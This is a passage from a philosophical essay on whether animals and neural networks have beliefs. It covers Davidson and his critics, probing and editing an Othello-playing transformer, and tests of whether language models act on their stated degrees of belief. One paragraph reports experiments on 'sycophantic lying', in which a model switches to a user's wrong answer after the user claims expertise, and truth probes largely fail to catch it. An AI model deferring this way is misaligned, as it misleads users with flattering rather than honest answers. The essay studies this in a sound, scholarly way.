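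Davidson did consider a harder case, from the philosopher Donald Weiss. Weiss imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a piece of shiny metal and tries to hammer it out, but it won't yield. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson objected to some of Weiss's wording, but he agreed that if Arthur is surprised, then Arthur has beliefs and reflects on them. To deny that Arthur could be surprised, Davidson has to rely on the link between language and the concept of belief, which he couldn't prove.

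Roskies raises two problems for that link. Two animals could respond to the same object and to each other without language, for example by acting together. And a creature can't learn that there is an outside world by comparing its responses with a companion's unless it already takes the companion to be part of that world.

Young children are a problem for Davidson's argument whichever way the evidence turns out. If two-year-olds don't yet grasp that beliefs can be false, the second premise is wrong about them. But some psychologists report signs of this understanding in infants who can't yet talk, and if they are right, the third premise is wrong. Davidson may have meant something less demanding by "the concept of belief". The least demanding version requires only grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, but Roskies thinks animals probably grasp that too.

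In 2015, Roskies saw no compelling evidence that animals think of others as having beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that chimpanzees and other apes have since passed a false-belief task, although researchers disagree about whether passing such a wordless test shows that an animal understands false beliefs. If it does, apes have the concept of belief, and Davidson's standard gives him no reason to deny that they believe things.

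### Glock's account without inner representations

Davidson and many of his critics treat belief as an attitude to a proposition and argue about whether a dog can have such an attitude. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock rejects this starting point in *Animal Minds: A Non-Representationalist Approach*, calling the term "propositional attitude" misguided. His main target is what he calls lingualism, the view that animals can't have beliefs, desires or intentions because the concepts of these states require a public language.

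On Glock's non-representationalist account, "the dog believes that the cat is up the oak" describes the dog, including what it has noticed and is ready to do. It doesn't relate the dog to a sentence, a map or anything else in its head. The words "the cat is up the oak" specify how things must be for the dog to be right. Glock allows animals only simple beliefs, the kind that can show in behaviour without language. Murphy gives a similar example from Wittgenstein, who said that a dog can expect its master to beat it, but not to beat it *tomorrow*. It's hard to imagine what the dog could do today that would show the second expectation.

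This approach avoids the question of which description of the oak is stored in the dog's head, and it leaves biologists a lot to explain. Ants on stilts ran too far because of a quantity stored inside them, and some stored trace of the chase presumably explains why the dog stopped at the oak. Glock can accept that such traces exist and deny that the belief is identical to any of them. But someone who thinks, like Carruthers, that a believer needs the right kind of inner states will think this leaves out what distinguishes a real believer from a good imitation.

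### Crows, parrots and sameness

Many who think belief requires language think concepts require it too. The philosopher Robert Brandom argues that a parrot that says "red" when it sees red things doesn't thereby have the concept of red, because it can't infer that the things are coloured or that they aren't green. So evidence that a bird has concepts has to come from a task it can't solve just by labelling things.

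Nelson, in *A Sellarsian Argument for Nonlinguistic Conceptual Capabilities*, thinks there is one. In experiments by Smirnova and colleagues (2021), crows and amazon parrots looked at a sample card and chose which of two other cards matched it. They first learned to match by colour, shape and number. They then chose correctly 79% of the time with new sets of cards, and 82% of the time when the cards matched only in size, which they hadn't been trained on.

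Nelson doesn't count this as proof that birds have concepts. A bird could pick out a feature of the sample, such as being large, and look for a card with the same feature. The maplike representations that Sellars attributed to animals would be enough for that.

The experimenters then gave the birds relational matching tasks, in which the correct card shares no physical feature with the sample. Here is an example:

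| Card | What is on it |
|---|---|
| Sample | A blue cross and a green square |
| First choice | A yellow triangle and a red circle |
| Second choice | A yellow triangle and a red triangle |

The first choice is correct, because its two shapes differ from each other, as the sample's do. The birds got 73% of these trials right without any training on relations, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They got 75% right on ordinary matching trials in the same sessions. *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks* (2011) describes judging relations between relations as a basis of analogical reasoning in people. Nelson argues that the birds must be aware of sameness and difference as such, since no object on the cards *is* the difference. He concludes that they have these concepts without language.

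*Spontaneous relational and object similarity in wild bumblebees* (2022) raises a simpler possibility, which is that animals may succeed at matching tasks by responding to how varied the stimuli look. A card with two different shapes looks more varied than a card with two triangles, so a crow could match cards by their variety. Doing that without training would still be impressive, but it might be closer to seeing that two rooms are equally cluttered than to thinking about difference.

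Even if Nelson is right that crows grasp sameness, they may not have the concept Davidson cares about, which is error. A crow could understand that two shapes differ without understanding that it could be mistaken about them. Nelson also cites experiments that are more relevant to Davidson, which he argues show that chimpanzees implicitly grasp the difference between how things look and how they are.

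### McDowell on what animals perceive

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell argues that human perception differs from animal perception because concepts shape it from the start, rather than being added afterwards. When you see that the cat is in the maple, your experience already presents something that you could accept, doubt or give as a reason for calling off the dog. A dog can also see the cat, and McDowell doesn't deny that it is sensitive to its surroundings, but he thinks that people have this sensitivity in a special form.

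Burge's work on constancy makes such a deep difference harder to accept, because vision scientists give similar explanations of how toads and people judge an object's real size. McDowell could reply that these explanations concern how the visual system works, not what it is for a person to have a reason.

He could say something similar about the crows. Nelson counts him among the philosophers who think that having a concept requires being able to give and ask for reasons, and no crow can explain why it chose a card. But if this is what having a concept means, even a perfect score on the matching task wouldn't show that a crow has one. The experiments then couldn't refute McDowell's claim, but we would also learn less from it about what crows can do.

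### What follows for the word "believes"

If Davidson is right, the dog doesn't believe the cat went up the oak, however useful it is to say that it does. He accepted that we explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better method. But he compared this to explaining a heat-seeking missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Someone who knew nothing about such missiles might be justified in saying this and would still be wrong. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the dog, because we have a better explanation of the missile's path, which is that the people who built it wanted to destroy aeroplanes. Davidson also thought that we find out what people believe by interpreting what they do as rational, and Roskies notes that he wouldn't refuse to attribute beliefs to a person who stayed silent.

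"Represents" could apply even if "believes" doesn't. The introduction to *Problems of Rationality* allows that information can be represented in a system that we can't interpret as *having* the information. So a follower of Davidson could say that something in the dog misrepresents where the cat is, but that the dog believes nothing. Davidson later acknowledged that we have words for mindless nature and words for thought, but no good way to describe what comes in between.

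He also would not have counted everything that produces sentences as a believer. In an essay on Alan Turing's test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person by answering questions, he argued that good answers don't show that the computer means anything. To mean something, it would need a history of dealing with other speakers and with the things it talks about.

Marcus, in *'Belief' and Belief*, defends a compromise that he traces partly to McDowell. The word "healthy" applies to both people and food, but in different but related senses. Marcus thinks "believes" similarly refers to different states in people and animals. Both kinds of state are incorrect if what is believed is false, and both should guide action accordingly. But people understand these standards and can judge their own beliefs by them. He compares the two uses of "belief" to calling both a rat's tail and a toy rat's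 tail a "tail".

That comparison seems too harsh on the dog, since a toy's tail does nothing for the toy, while the dog's state sends it to the oak. Marcus has a better example in Fido, who suspects his bone is in the neighbour's yard but won't go in because of the rottweiler. A person might stay out of the yard out of fear, or because they knew their evidence was weak. Marcus says we can't draw this distinction for a dog, but an experimenter could try by varying the danger and the strength of the scent separately. If Fido responded to each, that would show he is sensitive to the quality of his evidence, though not that he thinks about it.

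If Davidson is wrong, it can be literally true that the dog believes the cat went up the oak, even though no English sentence captures exactly what it believes. Roskies concludes that some animals have states that deserve to be called propositional attitudes. Davidson's point about networks would still matter, because a state that did nothing except make a dog bark at a tree would be a poor candidate for a belief. The state would be a better candidate if the dog also blocked the cat's way down, gave up when it saw the cat on the garden wall, and ignored the oak when it wasn't interested in cats.

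## A neural network that plays Othello

A language model's sentences are weak evidence of what it represents, because it learned from people's writing. Researchers have avoided this problem by studying a small network that learned from lists of moves in the board game Othello. The lists contain no description of the board, so if something in the network corresponds to the board, the network can't have copied it from them.

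### How a network learns to predict the next item

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. To train one to predict the next item in a sequence, engineers give it the start of the sequence, and it assigns a probability to every possible next item. A program compares these probabilities with the item that really came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that item more probable. After millions of repetitions, the engineers stop training and the weights no longer change. The network's internal activity is a different set of numbers, which it calculates afresh for each input on the way to its output. In a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, each item in the sequence has its own list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, and each layer adds something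 to every list, drawing partly on the lists for earlier items.

### Sixty squares and no board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on Othello. In the game, two players, one with black discs and one with white, take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change to the player's colour.

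In the notation of the study, letters name the rows and numbers name the columns. If Black opens by playing C5, the white disc on D5 turns black, and the middle of the board looks like this:

| | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | | | | |
| **C** | | | black | |
| **D** | | black | black | |
| **E** | | white | black | |
| **F** | | | | |

White can now play C4, C6 or E6, because each move traps a black disc between the new white disc and the one on E4.

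The network received only the names of the squares played in each game, in order. It started with random weights, and nobody gave it the rules or told it that C5 is next to D5. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of randomly chosen legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships.

The network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games, 5.17% after training on championship games, and 93.29% with no training. To check whether the network was just memorising games, the researchers trained another version without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its most probable move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

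### Reading the board off the activity

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off a network's internal activity. Here, the probe took the 512 numbers that one layer of the network calculated after the latest move and classified each square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, it got 1.7% of squares wrong for the network trained on random games and 9.4% for the championship network. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network, which is a useful baseline because even random weights pass on some information about earlier moves.

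These probes were small neural networks. A linear probe, which can only multiply each of the 512 numbers by a fixed weight and add the results, got more than 20% of squares wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the network didn't encode the board in a simple linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network does represent the board linearly, but relative to the player about to move. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". At the best layer, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the categories were black, white and empty. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a linear probe can't work out its colour by adding together whose disc it is and whose turn it is. The network's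 scheme makes sense because the same rule applies to both players. Nanda and colleagues took this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board state even from a single-layer Othello network, so estimating the board apparently doesn't take a long calculation.

### What a successful probe leaves open

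In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the position. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein imagine a network that only passes the list along, and a probe that learned the rules of the game during its own training. The probe would report the board correctly even though the network had never computed it. The control with the untrained network and the success of linear probes, which are too simple to compute the position from a list of moves, both make this unlikely in the real case.

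The network might still work out the board and never use it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in language models that carry out intermediate steps as internal activity instead of writing them down. Earlier researchers had decoded this activity during a task that involved following links in a graph, and had found what looked like a systematic search. Aswal and colleagues found the same pattern in a control model that lacked the mechanism supposed to produce it. Removing the intermediate steps from one model barely changed its accuracy on the graph task, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but reduced its accuracy on arithmetic from 35.7% to 7.7%. Decoding the steps couldn't have shown that they mattered much more for arithmetic.

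A successful probe therefore shows only that information is present. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* how researchers compiled a rich catalogue of such information between 2016 and 2019, but they caution that drawing conclusions from it still requires care.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used the board by changing its internal activity and watching its moves, which is called an intervention. They started at a middle layer and adjusted the activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. In one of their examples, the original disc reappeared at the next layer, presumably because that layer could still use the unedited activity for earlier moves. They therefore repeated the edit at every later layer.

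Suppose we change D5 in the position above back to white. White could then legally play B5, C4, D3, E6 or F5, but no longer C6. No real game can reach this position, since Black's opening move has to turn a disc. If the network adds B5, D3 and F5 to its predictions and drops C6, it can't be recalling a game.

Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced positions reachable in legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For each edit, they counted as errors any of the network's top predictions that were illegal on the edited board and any legal moves missing from those predictions. The network averaged 0.12 errors for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. If the edits had done nothing, the averages would have been 2.68 and 2.59.

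Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a simpler edit. Their linear probe picks out a direction in the network's activity for each option on each square. To turn one of "your" discs into "mine", they added some of the "mine" direction for that square:

x′ = x + αv

Here x is the activity, v is the direction and α sets how far to push. The edit gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without it. Pushing towards "empty" could also erase a disc, which gave 0.02 errors.

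Interventions can also mislead, because an edit can put a network into a state that it would never reach by itself, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose that the network's natural states all lie within a circle of radius r centred on the origin, and that two of them are (r, 0) and (0, r). An experimenter who takes one coordinate from each can create the state (r, r), which is outside the circle, at a distance of r√2 from the centre. Such a state could activate pathways that normally do nothing, and the output might then match the experimenter's prediction for the wrong reason.

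Grant and colleagues show that this is a common risk, but to explain the Othello results, a dormant pathway would have to produce the right set of legal moves for hundreds of positions, under two methods of editing. The edits seem much more likely to work through the pathways the network normally uses.

### One board or many local rules?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this account as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats the network as having an internal model of the game. But some findings suggest that the network works less neatly than this.

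Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the network's representation of the board and its predicted legal moves each became correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. Late in the game few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so a cruder method may be good enough. The board still mattered, because editing it after move 30 changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edit. The network seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

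Goldstein and Levinstein report a suggestion that the network works out its moves from the board using thousands of one-shot rules instead of a few simple principles. One such rule might be that C6 is legal if C6 is empty, D5 is "yours" and E4 is "mine".

Such rules count against the idea that the network has grasped the general principle of trapping discs, the way the network in Queloz's example grasped clock arithmetic. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that it represents the board. An empty square, a run of the opponent's discs and one of the player's own discs can line up in 960 ways on an Othello board, excluding moves to the four central squares, where nobody ever plays. A network that had learned all 960 patterns separately would never make an illegal move, but it would still need information about what was on each square to apply them. The network could do without the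 full board only if it used cruder rules, as it may late in the game.

The version trained on championship games has a more serious problem. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, who found that this version may predict a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even though both sequences lead to the same board. When they replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games went wrong. The version trained on random games didn't have this weakness. It was trained on nearly 180 times as many games, and the probe had already recovered the board from it much more accurately. So two networks with the same design can differ in how far they represent the board.

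Even the better version gives some probability to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues added up this probability across all illegal moves, instead of looking only at the network's top prediction. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by move 58. They also fed the network illegal moves and measured how far its activity shifted from one move to the next. A randomly chosen illegal move scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen legal one about 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Something in the network therefore responds to illegal moves, but Cao and colleagues leave open whether this response affects what the network does.

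Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that the models had learned very similar features of the board. They consider this considerably stronger evidence than the original experiments. It does show that the result isn't a quirk of one network, but the edits are still better evidence. Landau and Keren argue that similarity between networks can't establish what any of them represents, and they cite a mathematical result that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches.

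### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity in a network represents something. Harding had in mind properties of language, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, but the conditions apply just as well to a disc on D5.

**Information.** The activity must carry information about the thing. Both kinds of probe show that it does, and the comparison with an untrained network shows that training put most of that information there in a usable form.

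**Use.** The network must use this information to perform its task. The edits are good evidence that the version trained on random games does. Li and colleagues also measured how much each square contributed to a prediction. In the random-game version, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned to predict good moves.

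The network's activity represents the board only if it can also misrepresent it. After experimenters edit the activity, it corresponds to a white disc on D5 even though the moves played put a black one there, and the network's predictions are wrong in just the way this mistake would explain. The ants on stilts were similar, since experimenters caused their error too and could predict its effects.

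Even without interference, the probe detects no fully correct board in any layer late in some games. It's harder to be sure that these errors are misrepresentations by the network, because the probe might be at fault. One could check whether the illegal moves that the network predicts would have been legal on the board that the probe reports. If they usually would have been, the mistake would be in the network.

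The network therefore satisfies all three conditions, at least in the version trained on random games. But as *Representation in large language models* points out, Harding's conditions are relative to a task, and the researcher chooses how to describe the task. Describing it as "finding legal moves on a board" or as "continuing a string of symbols" affects what the network's states are supposed to be about.

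### Can training fix the content?

The state for D5 might mean that there is a white disc on D5, or only that the moves so far form a string that certain other strings are allowed to follow. In real games, these are either both true or both false. The same difficulty arose over whether the frog's state represents flies or small dark moving things, and the main proposal for resolving it was to appeal to selected function.

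Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can serve the role that natural selection has in teleosemantics. They don't think it matters that mutations are random whereas training moves the weights towards better predictions. Selection and training both keep what works, and this sets a standard for what the system is supposed to do.

Training might give the disc states their function through the penalty it puts on predictions. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next move. After Black plays C5, a random player picks each of the three legal replies a third of the time. A perfect network would give each reply a probability of 1/3, for a penalty of ln 3, or about 1.10. A network that used only the fact that C5 was taken would spread its probability evenly over the 59 empty squares, for a penalty of ln 59, or about 4.08. To do better, it has to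 separate legal moves from illegal ones, and whether a move is legal depends on the discs. Training therefore favoured weights that made the network's activity vary with the discs and made its predictions depend on that activity.

This seems enough to give the disc states a selected function. That function depends less on people than the thermostat's does. People trained the Othello network to predict moves, and it learned to keep track of discs as a means of doing so, without anyone deciding that it should.

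The network's training doesn't settle whether its internal state represents discs on the board or strings of symbols. The network was trained to predict the next symbol, and either description explains how the state helped with that.

### Can structure fix it?

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks whether a language model's states could represent the world by matching its structure, as the map of the London Underground does. He accepts that a match alone isn't enough. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog wouldn't be representing asteroids.

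Williams thinks that the system has to exploit the match. This means that its processing must be sensitive to the internal relations, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the external ones. The asteroids fail the second condition because they make no difference to whether the frog catches anything.

Li and colleagues found that the probe's directions for the different squares form a rough grid that resembles a small map of the board, with neighbouring squares close together. But nobody showed that the network uses the closeness of these directions, and an untrained network produced a jumbled version of the same grid. The neurones that implement the rule for trapping discs, which Cao and colleagues report are concentrated in the later layers, are better evidence of a map. Such a neurone has to combine the states for squares that lie in a line, so the network's connections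 reflect which squares line up on the board, and the network's moves are legal only because of this.

#### Discs or strings?

Williams suggests a way to test whether a network relies on its activity matching the world or matching patterns in the text. An experimenter could adjust the activity to fit one or the other better and see which adjustment improves the network's performance more. This works only where the two differ. For example, people may mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, so a network's states could match either the actual capital or the city mentioned more often.

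In Othello, no adjustment of this kind can separate the discs from the full list of legal moves, because the list determines the discs. The edits that produced unreachable positions come closest to Williams's test. No legal string of moves leads to those positions, so the edited activity can't stand for such a string. The network still predicted moves that would be legal in those positions. Someone who thinks the activity stands for strings of moves could reply that the activity linked to each square's state stands for a separate feature of the string, and that the edit combined features that never occur together. But the only simple way to say what these features have in common is to describe a board.

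The choice may also matter less than it seems. Two people can play Othello by post, writing down their moves without setting out any discs. There is still a fact about who holds D5, and a player who gets it wrong will make illegal moves. The moves and the rules alone determine the position in their game. If the network represents positions in this sense, it represents the game, even if it has never encountered a physical board or discs.

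Cities are different from Othello games, because writing that Warsaw is the capital of Poland doesn't make it the capital. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". A model trained only to predict text would succeed by answering "Warsaw", since that is the probable next word. He thinks the same answer would be a failure for a model also trained on people's ratings of its answers for qualities such as honesty, because this training selects answers partly for being true. Even a model trained only to predict text might represent real capitals as a step towards predicting words, but researchers would need to show this separately.

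Goldstein and Levinstein also point out that the Othello evidence is limited, because the game's rules work rather like a grammar, allowing some sequences and forbidding others. A network can learn these rules without learning how physical things behave.

### The network beside the frog

To apply the second-order analogy, we have to ask whether the network's state relates to the board and the move in the same way that the frog's state relates to the fly and the strike.

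| | The frog | The Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A fly | The disc on D5 in the current game |
| Inner state | Activity in the visual brain | Activity along the direction for D5 |
| How the state depends on the object | It changes when the fly moves | It changes when a move turns the disc |
| How the act depends on the state | The activity steers the tongue | The activity makes some moves more probable and others less |
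| Why the state is there | It helped ancestors to eat | It helped to predict the next move in training |
| Failure | The tongue meets a pellet | The network predicts an illegal move |

The fourth relation is easier to demonstrate in the network than in the frog. Ewert's group had to destroy part of a toad's brain to change what it hunted, which also damaged its judgement of distance. Nanda and colleagues could change one square of the network's board and leave the rest almost unchanged.

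The match is weakest in how the state depends on the object. Light from the fly reaches the frog's eye, but no disc ever acts on the network, and in the random games there may never have been a disc. Goldstein and Levinstein offer a useful comparison with a barometer, whose reading carries information about a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. A fall in air pressure causes both. Similarly, the moves determine the position and cause the network's activity, so the activity can carry information about the position even if the position doesn't act on anything.

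Decoupling, the ability to work with something absent, is hard to assess here. The network never sees the board, but it receives the whole list of moves every time it makes a prediction and works out the board from that list again. A desert ant has to keep its running total because its earlier steps are gone. The network is more like a person judging how far away a cup is, who has to work out the distance from what they see but doesn't have to remember it.

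The network also has no equivalent of the frog's meal. Nobody has to play the move it predicts, and once training is over, nothing happens to the network if the move is illegal. A theory based on selected function can accept this, since it depends only on why the state came to be there. But someone who thinks a representation must matter to the survival of whatever has it will conclude that the frog has representations and the network doesn't.

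The network does better than the frog at recombining its states. It can represent each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" whatever is on the others, and the edits to unreachable positions show that it can use combinations that were not in its training data. Within the game, this comes close to meeting the generality constraint. But the network can use a position only to predict what might come next. A person who believes that White holds D5 can also regret it, tell a friend about it or suspect the opponent of having moved a disc.

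## Whether a language model acts on what it says it believes

Unlike the Othello network, a language model answers many kinds of question about the same subject. Researchers can therefore check whether its answers and decisions are consistent with one another, as a believer's would be.

### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number, read as a model's degree of belief, could predict both what the model said and what it decided. They used nine models and three kinds of problem:

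- deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and medical history
- judging whether a particular player is a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to find the few who are secretly working against them
- predicting which of two conditions in a social science experiment leads to the higher average result

There were 500 cases of each kind, and each model gave 16 outputs for every case. For a patient, it stated the probability of kidney disease as a number and rated it on two multiple-choice scales. The other 13 outputs were yes-or-no decisions. One was simply whether to test the patient, and the other twelve used three framings. Smolin and Wilder either gave the model a threshold and told it to test if the probability of disease was at least that high, told it how much worse it was to miss a sick patient than to test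 a healthy one, or offered it a bet that the patient was ill. They matched the numbers so that the three framings called for the same decision.

A single number can encode any behaviour at all if nothing limits how people read it, just as a page number can pick out any page of instructions. So Smolin and Wilder allowed only a simple relationship between the number and each decision:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + β ln[z/(1 − z)]

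Here z is the model's degree of belief that the patient is ill, p is the probability that it decides to test, and ln is the natural logarithm. The odds are z/(1 − z), so a degree of belief of 0.6 means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For each type of decision, α and β are the same for every patient, while z varies. Together α and β determine how high z must be before the model usually tests, and β also determines how sharply its choices change around that point. Since β must be positive, a stronger belief that the patient is ill always makes testing more likely.

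Smolin and Wilder first estimated α and β from one set of cases. Then, for each new patient, they inferred z from the model's three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse, inferring z from the decisions and predicting the probability answers.

### What a degree of belief of 0.6 should lead to

Suppose a model's degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease is 60%. The table shows what it should do if the threshold for acting is 33% and if it is 75%. The 75% threshold is added for illustration, since the highest in the study was 33.3%.

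| Framing | Act above 33% | Act above 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 60% is above 33%, so test | 60% is below 75%, so don't test |
| Bet | Win 2 points or lose 1. The average result is a gain of 0.8, so accept | Win 1 point or lose 3. The average result is a loss of 0.6, so decline |
| Cost of mistakes | Missing a sick patient costs 2 and a needless test costs 1. Testing costs 0.4 on average and not testing costs 1.2, so test | Missing a sick patient costs 1 and a needless test costs 3. Testing costs 1.2 on average and not testing costs 0.6, so don't test |

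A real model's choices are partly random. To allow for this while using one rule for every threshold, Smolin and Wilder wrote the equation in another form, in which t is the threshold:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + β(ln[z/(1 − z)] − ln[t/(1 − t)])

If α is 0, the odds that the model acts are the ratio of the odds for z to the odds for t, raised to the power β. At a threshold of one third, the odds for t are 0.5. The odds for z are 1.5, so the ratio is 3. With β = 5, the odds of acting are 3⁵, or 243 to 1, so the model tests the patient 99.6% of the time. At a threshold of 75%, the same model tests only about 3% of the time. With β = 1, it tests 75% of the time at the lower threshold and 33% at the higher one, so its choices are much harder to predict.

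The model would be inconsistent if it regularly tested this patient when told to test above a 75% chance of illness but not when told to test above 33%, because no degree of belief could explain both choices. It would also be inconsistent if it rated one patient more likely to be ill than another but, given the same threshold for both, tested only the less likely one.

The case is less clear when a model gives a probability of 60% but declines the first bet. It may accept only better odds whenever an instruction mentions betting, as a cautious person might. An observer who knew this could still predict its choices from its degree of belief, although the choices wouldn't match the instructions.

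### How well the number predicted

Smolin and Wilder measured success mainly with the concordance index. This is the share of pairs of patients, one whom the model tested and one whom it didn't, in which the prediction ranked the two correctly. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95 for the most capable models and much lower for the less capable ones. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more complicated curves, didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

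Smolin and Wilder also tested the shared equation in new settings. They estimated it from two of the three framings and predicted decisions in the third, and did the same with the three kinds of problem. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the best models, even when both the framing and the kind of problem were new, but became considerably worse for weaker models.

Wording also affected weaker models, which often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. This effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models. For those models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so their stated beliefs were a good guide to their decisions.

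These decisions were hypothetical, so nobody tested a patient because of them, and the models gained nothing from the points they won. Every prompt also told the model to reason before answering, so a capable model could write down an estimate and compare it with the threshold. That would explain the consistency without making it less real, since people also decide by estimating how likely something is. But the results don't show whether a model would be as consistent when nobody draws its attention to a belief that matters to the task.

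### Four standards for an inner state

Smolin and Wilder looked only at outputs. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein argue that researchers should look for beliefs inside language models, because a model's behaviour is limited to text and researchers can inspect and change everything in the network. They propose four standards for calling an inner state belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

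**Accuracy.** The state should usually mark true sentences as true on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer. Otherwise, it couldn't help explain why the model does so well. But in any practical set of test sentences, truth correlates with many other properties, such as being easy to check online or being believed by most Westerners.

To be coherent, a state that marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the denial of each as false. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it's even and that it's odd.

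Under the **uniformity** standard, the same method of reading a model's internal state should work for cities, plants and arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein describe this standard as pragmatic. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't use what they learned about one subject to find out what the model believes about another.

The **use** criterion is that the model should rely on the state when it produces its answers. For example, researchers could alter the model's activity so that "umbrellas keep people dry" counts as false inside it, then ask what to carry in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence of use. This is harder to test than it was in Othello, because a belief's effects depend on the believer's goals, and true beliefs help a liar as well as an honest adviser.

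### What truth probes have found

Researchers train truth probes to tell true sentences from false ones. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported high accuracy with such probes, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found a likely reason in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. In a 32-layer version of Meta's Llama model, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on such sentences from the fourth layer, but it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards until about the tenth. A probe that detected only whether a city and a country go together would make this mistake. By the middle layers, the probe handled both kinds of sentence.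 For arithmetic, and for counting how many cities in a list are in Germany, probes could detect truth only in later layers, and they did worse as the number of steps grew.

Negation is also less of a problem in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that in a small, older Llama model, probes trained on plain statements carried over to negated ones on none of six topics, while in a much larger, newer one they did so on all six. Smolin and Wilder's behavioural results improved with capability too.

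Uniformity, meaning that a model represents truth the same way across subjects, is harder to establish. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on seven sets of questions pointed in different directions and didn't transfer from one set to another. But Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They conclude that a model contains both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject may pick up a mixture of them.

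The general direction also works on fiction, so we should hesitate to call it belief. One of the true sentences was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Readers of Tolkien agree with this, but they don't believe that Frodo existed. A direction that classifies the sentence the same way as a fact about boiling water may track something closer to the right thing to say than to belief.

The probes mostly failed on what Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying. The researchers asked a model a science question, then asked it again after a user claimed relevant expertise and gave a different answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 at detecting these lies, where guessing scores 0.5. But the switch is a lie only if the model still took its first answer to be right. A student might sincerely change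 her mind when a mathematician with a doctorate disagrees with her. If the model did the same, a probe that found no lie would be correct.

The general direction also did poorly on use. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activity along a specialised direction, the model became more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Pushing along the general direction slightly reduced that relative confidence. So the model didn't seem to rely on the state that best met the standard of uniformity.

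### Belief or acceptance?

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that better probes still wouldn't be enough. It uses the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A defence lawyer may accept throughout a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides her reasoning, stays fairly consistent and comes up in many contexts, so an inner state of acceptance could meet the four standards quite well.

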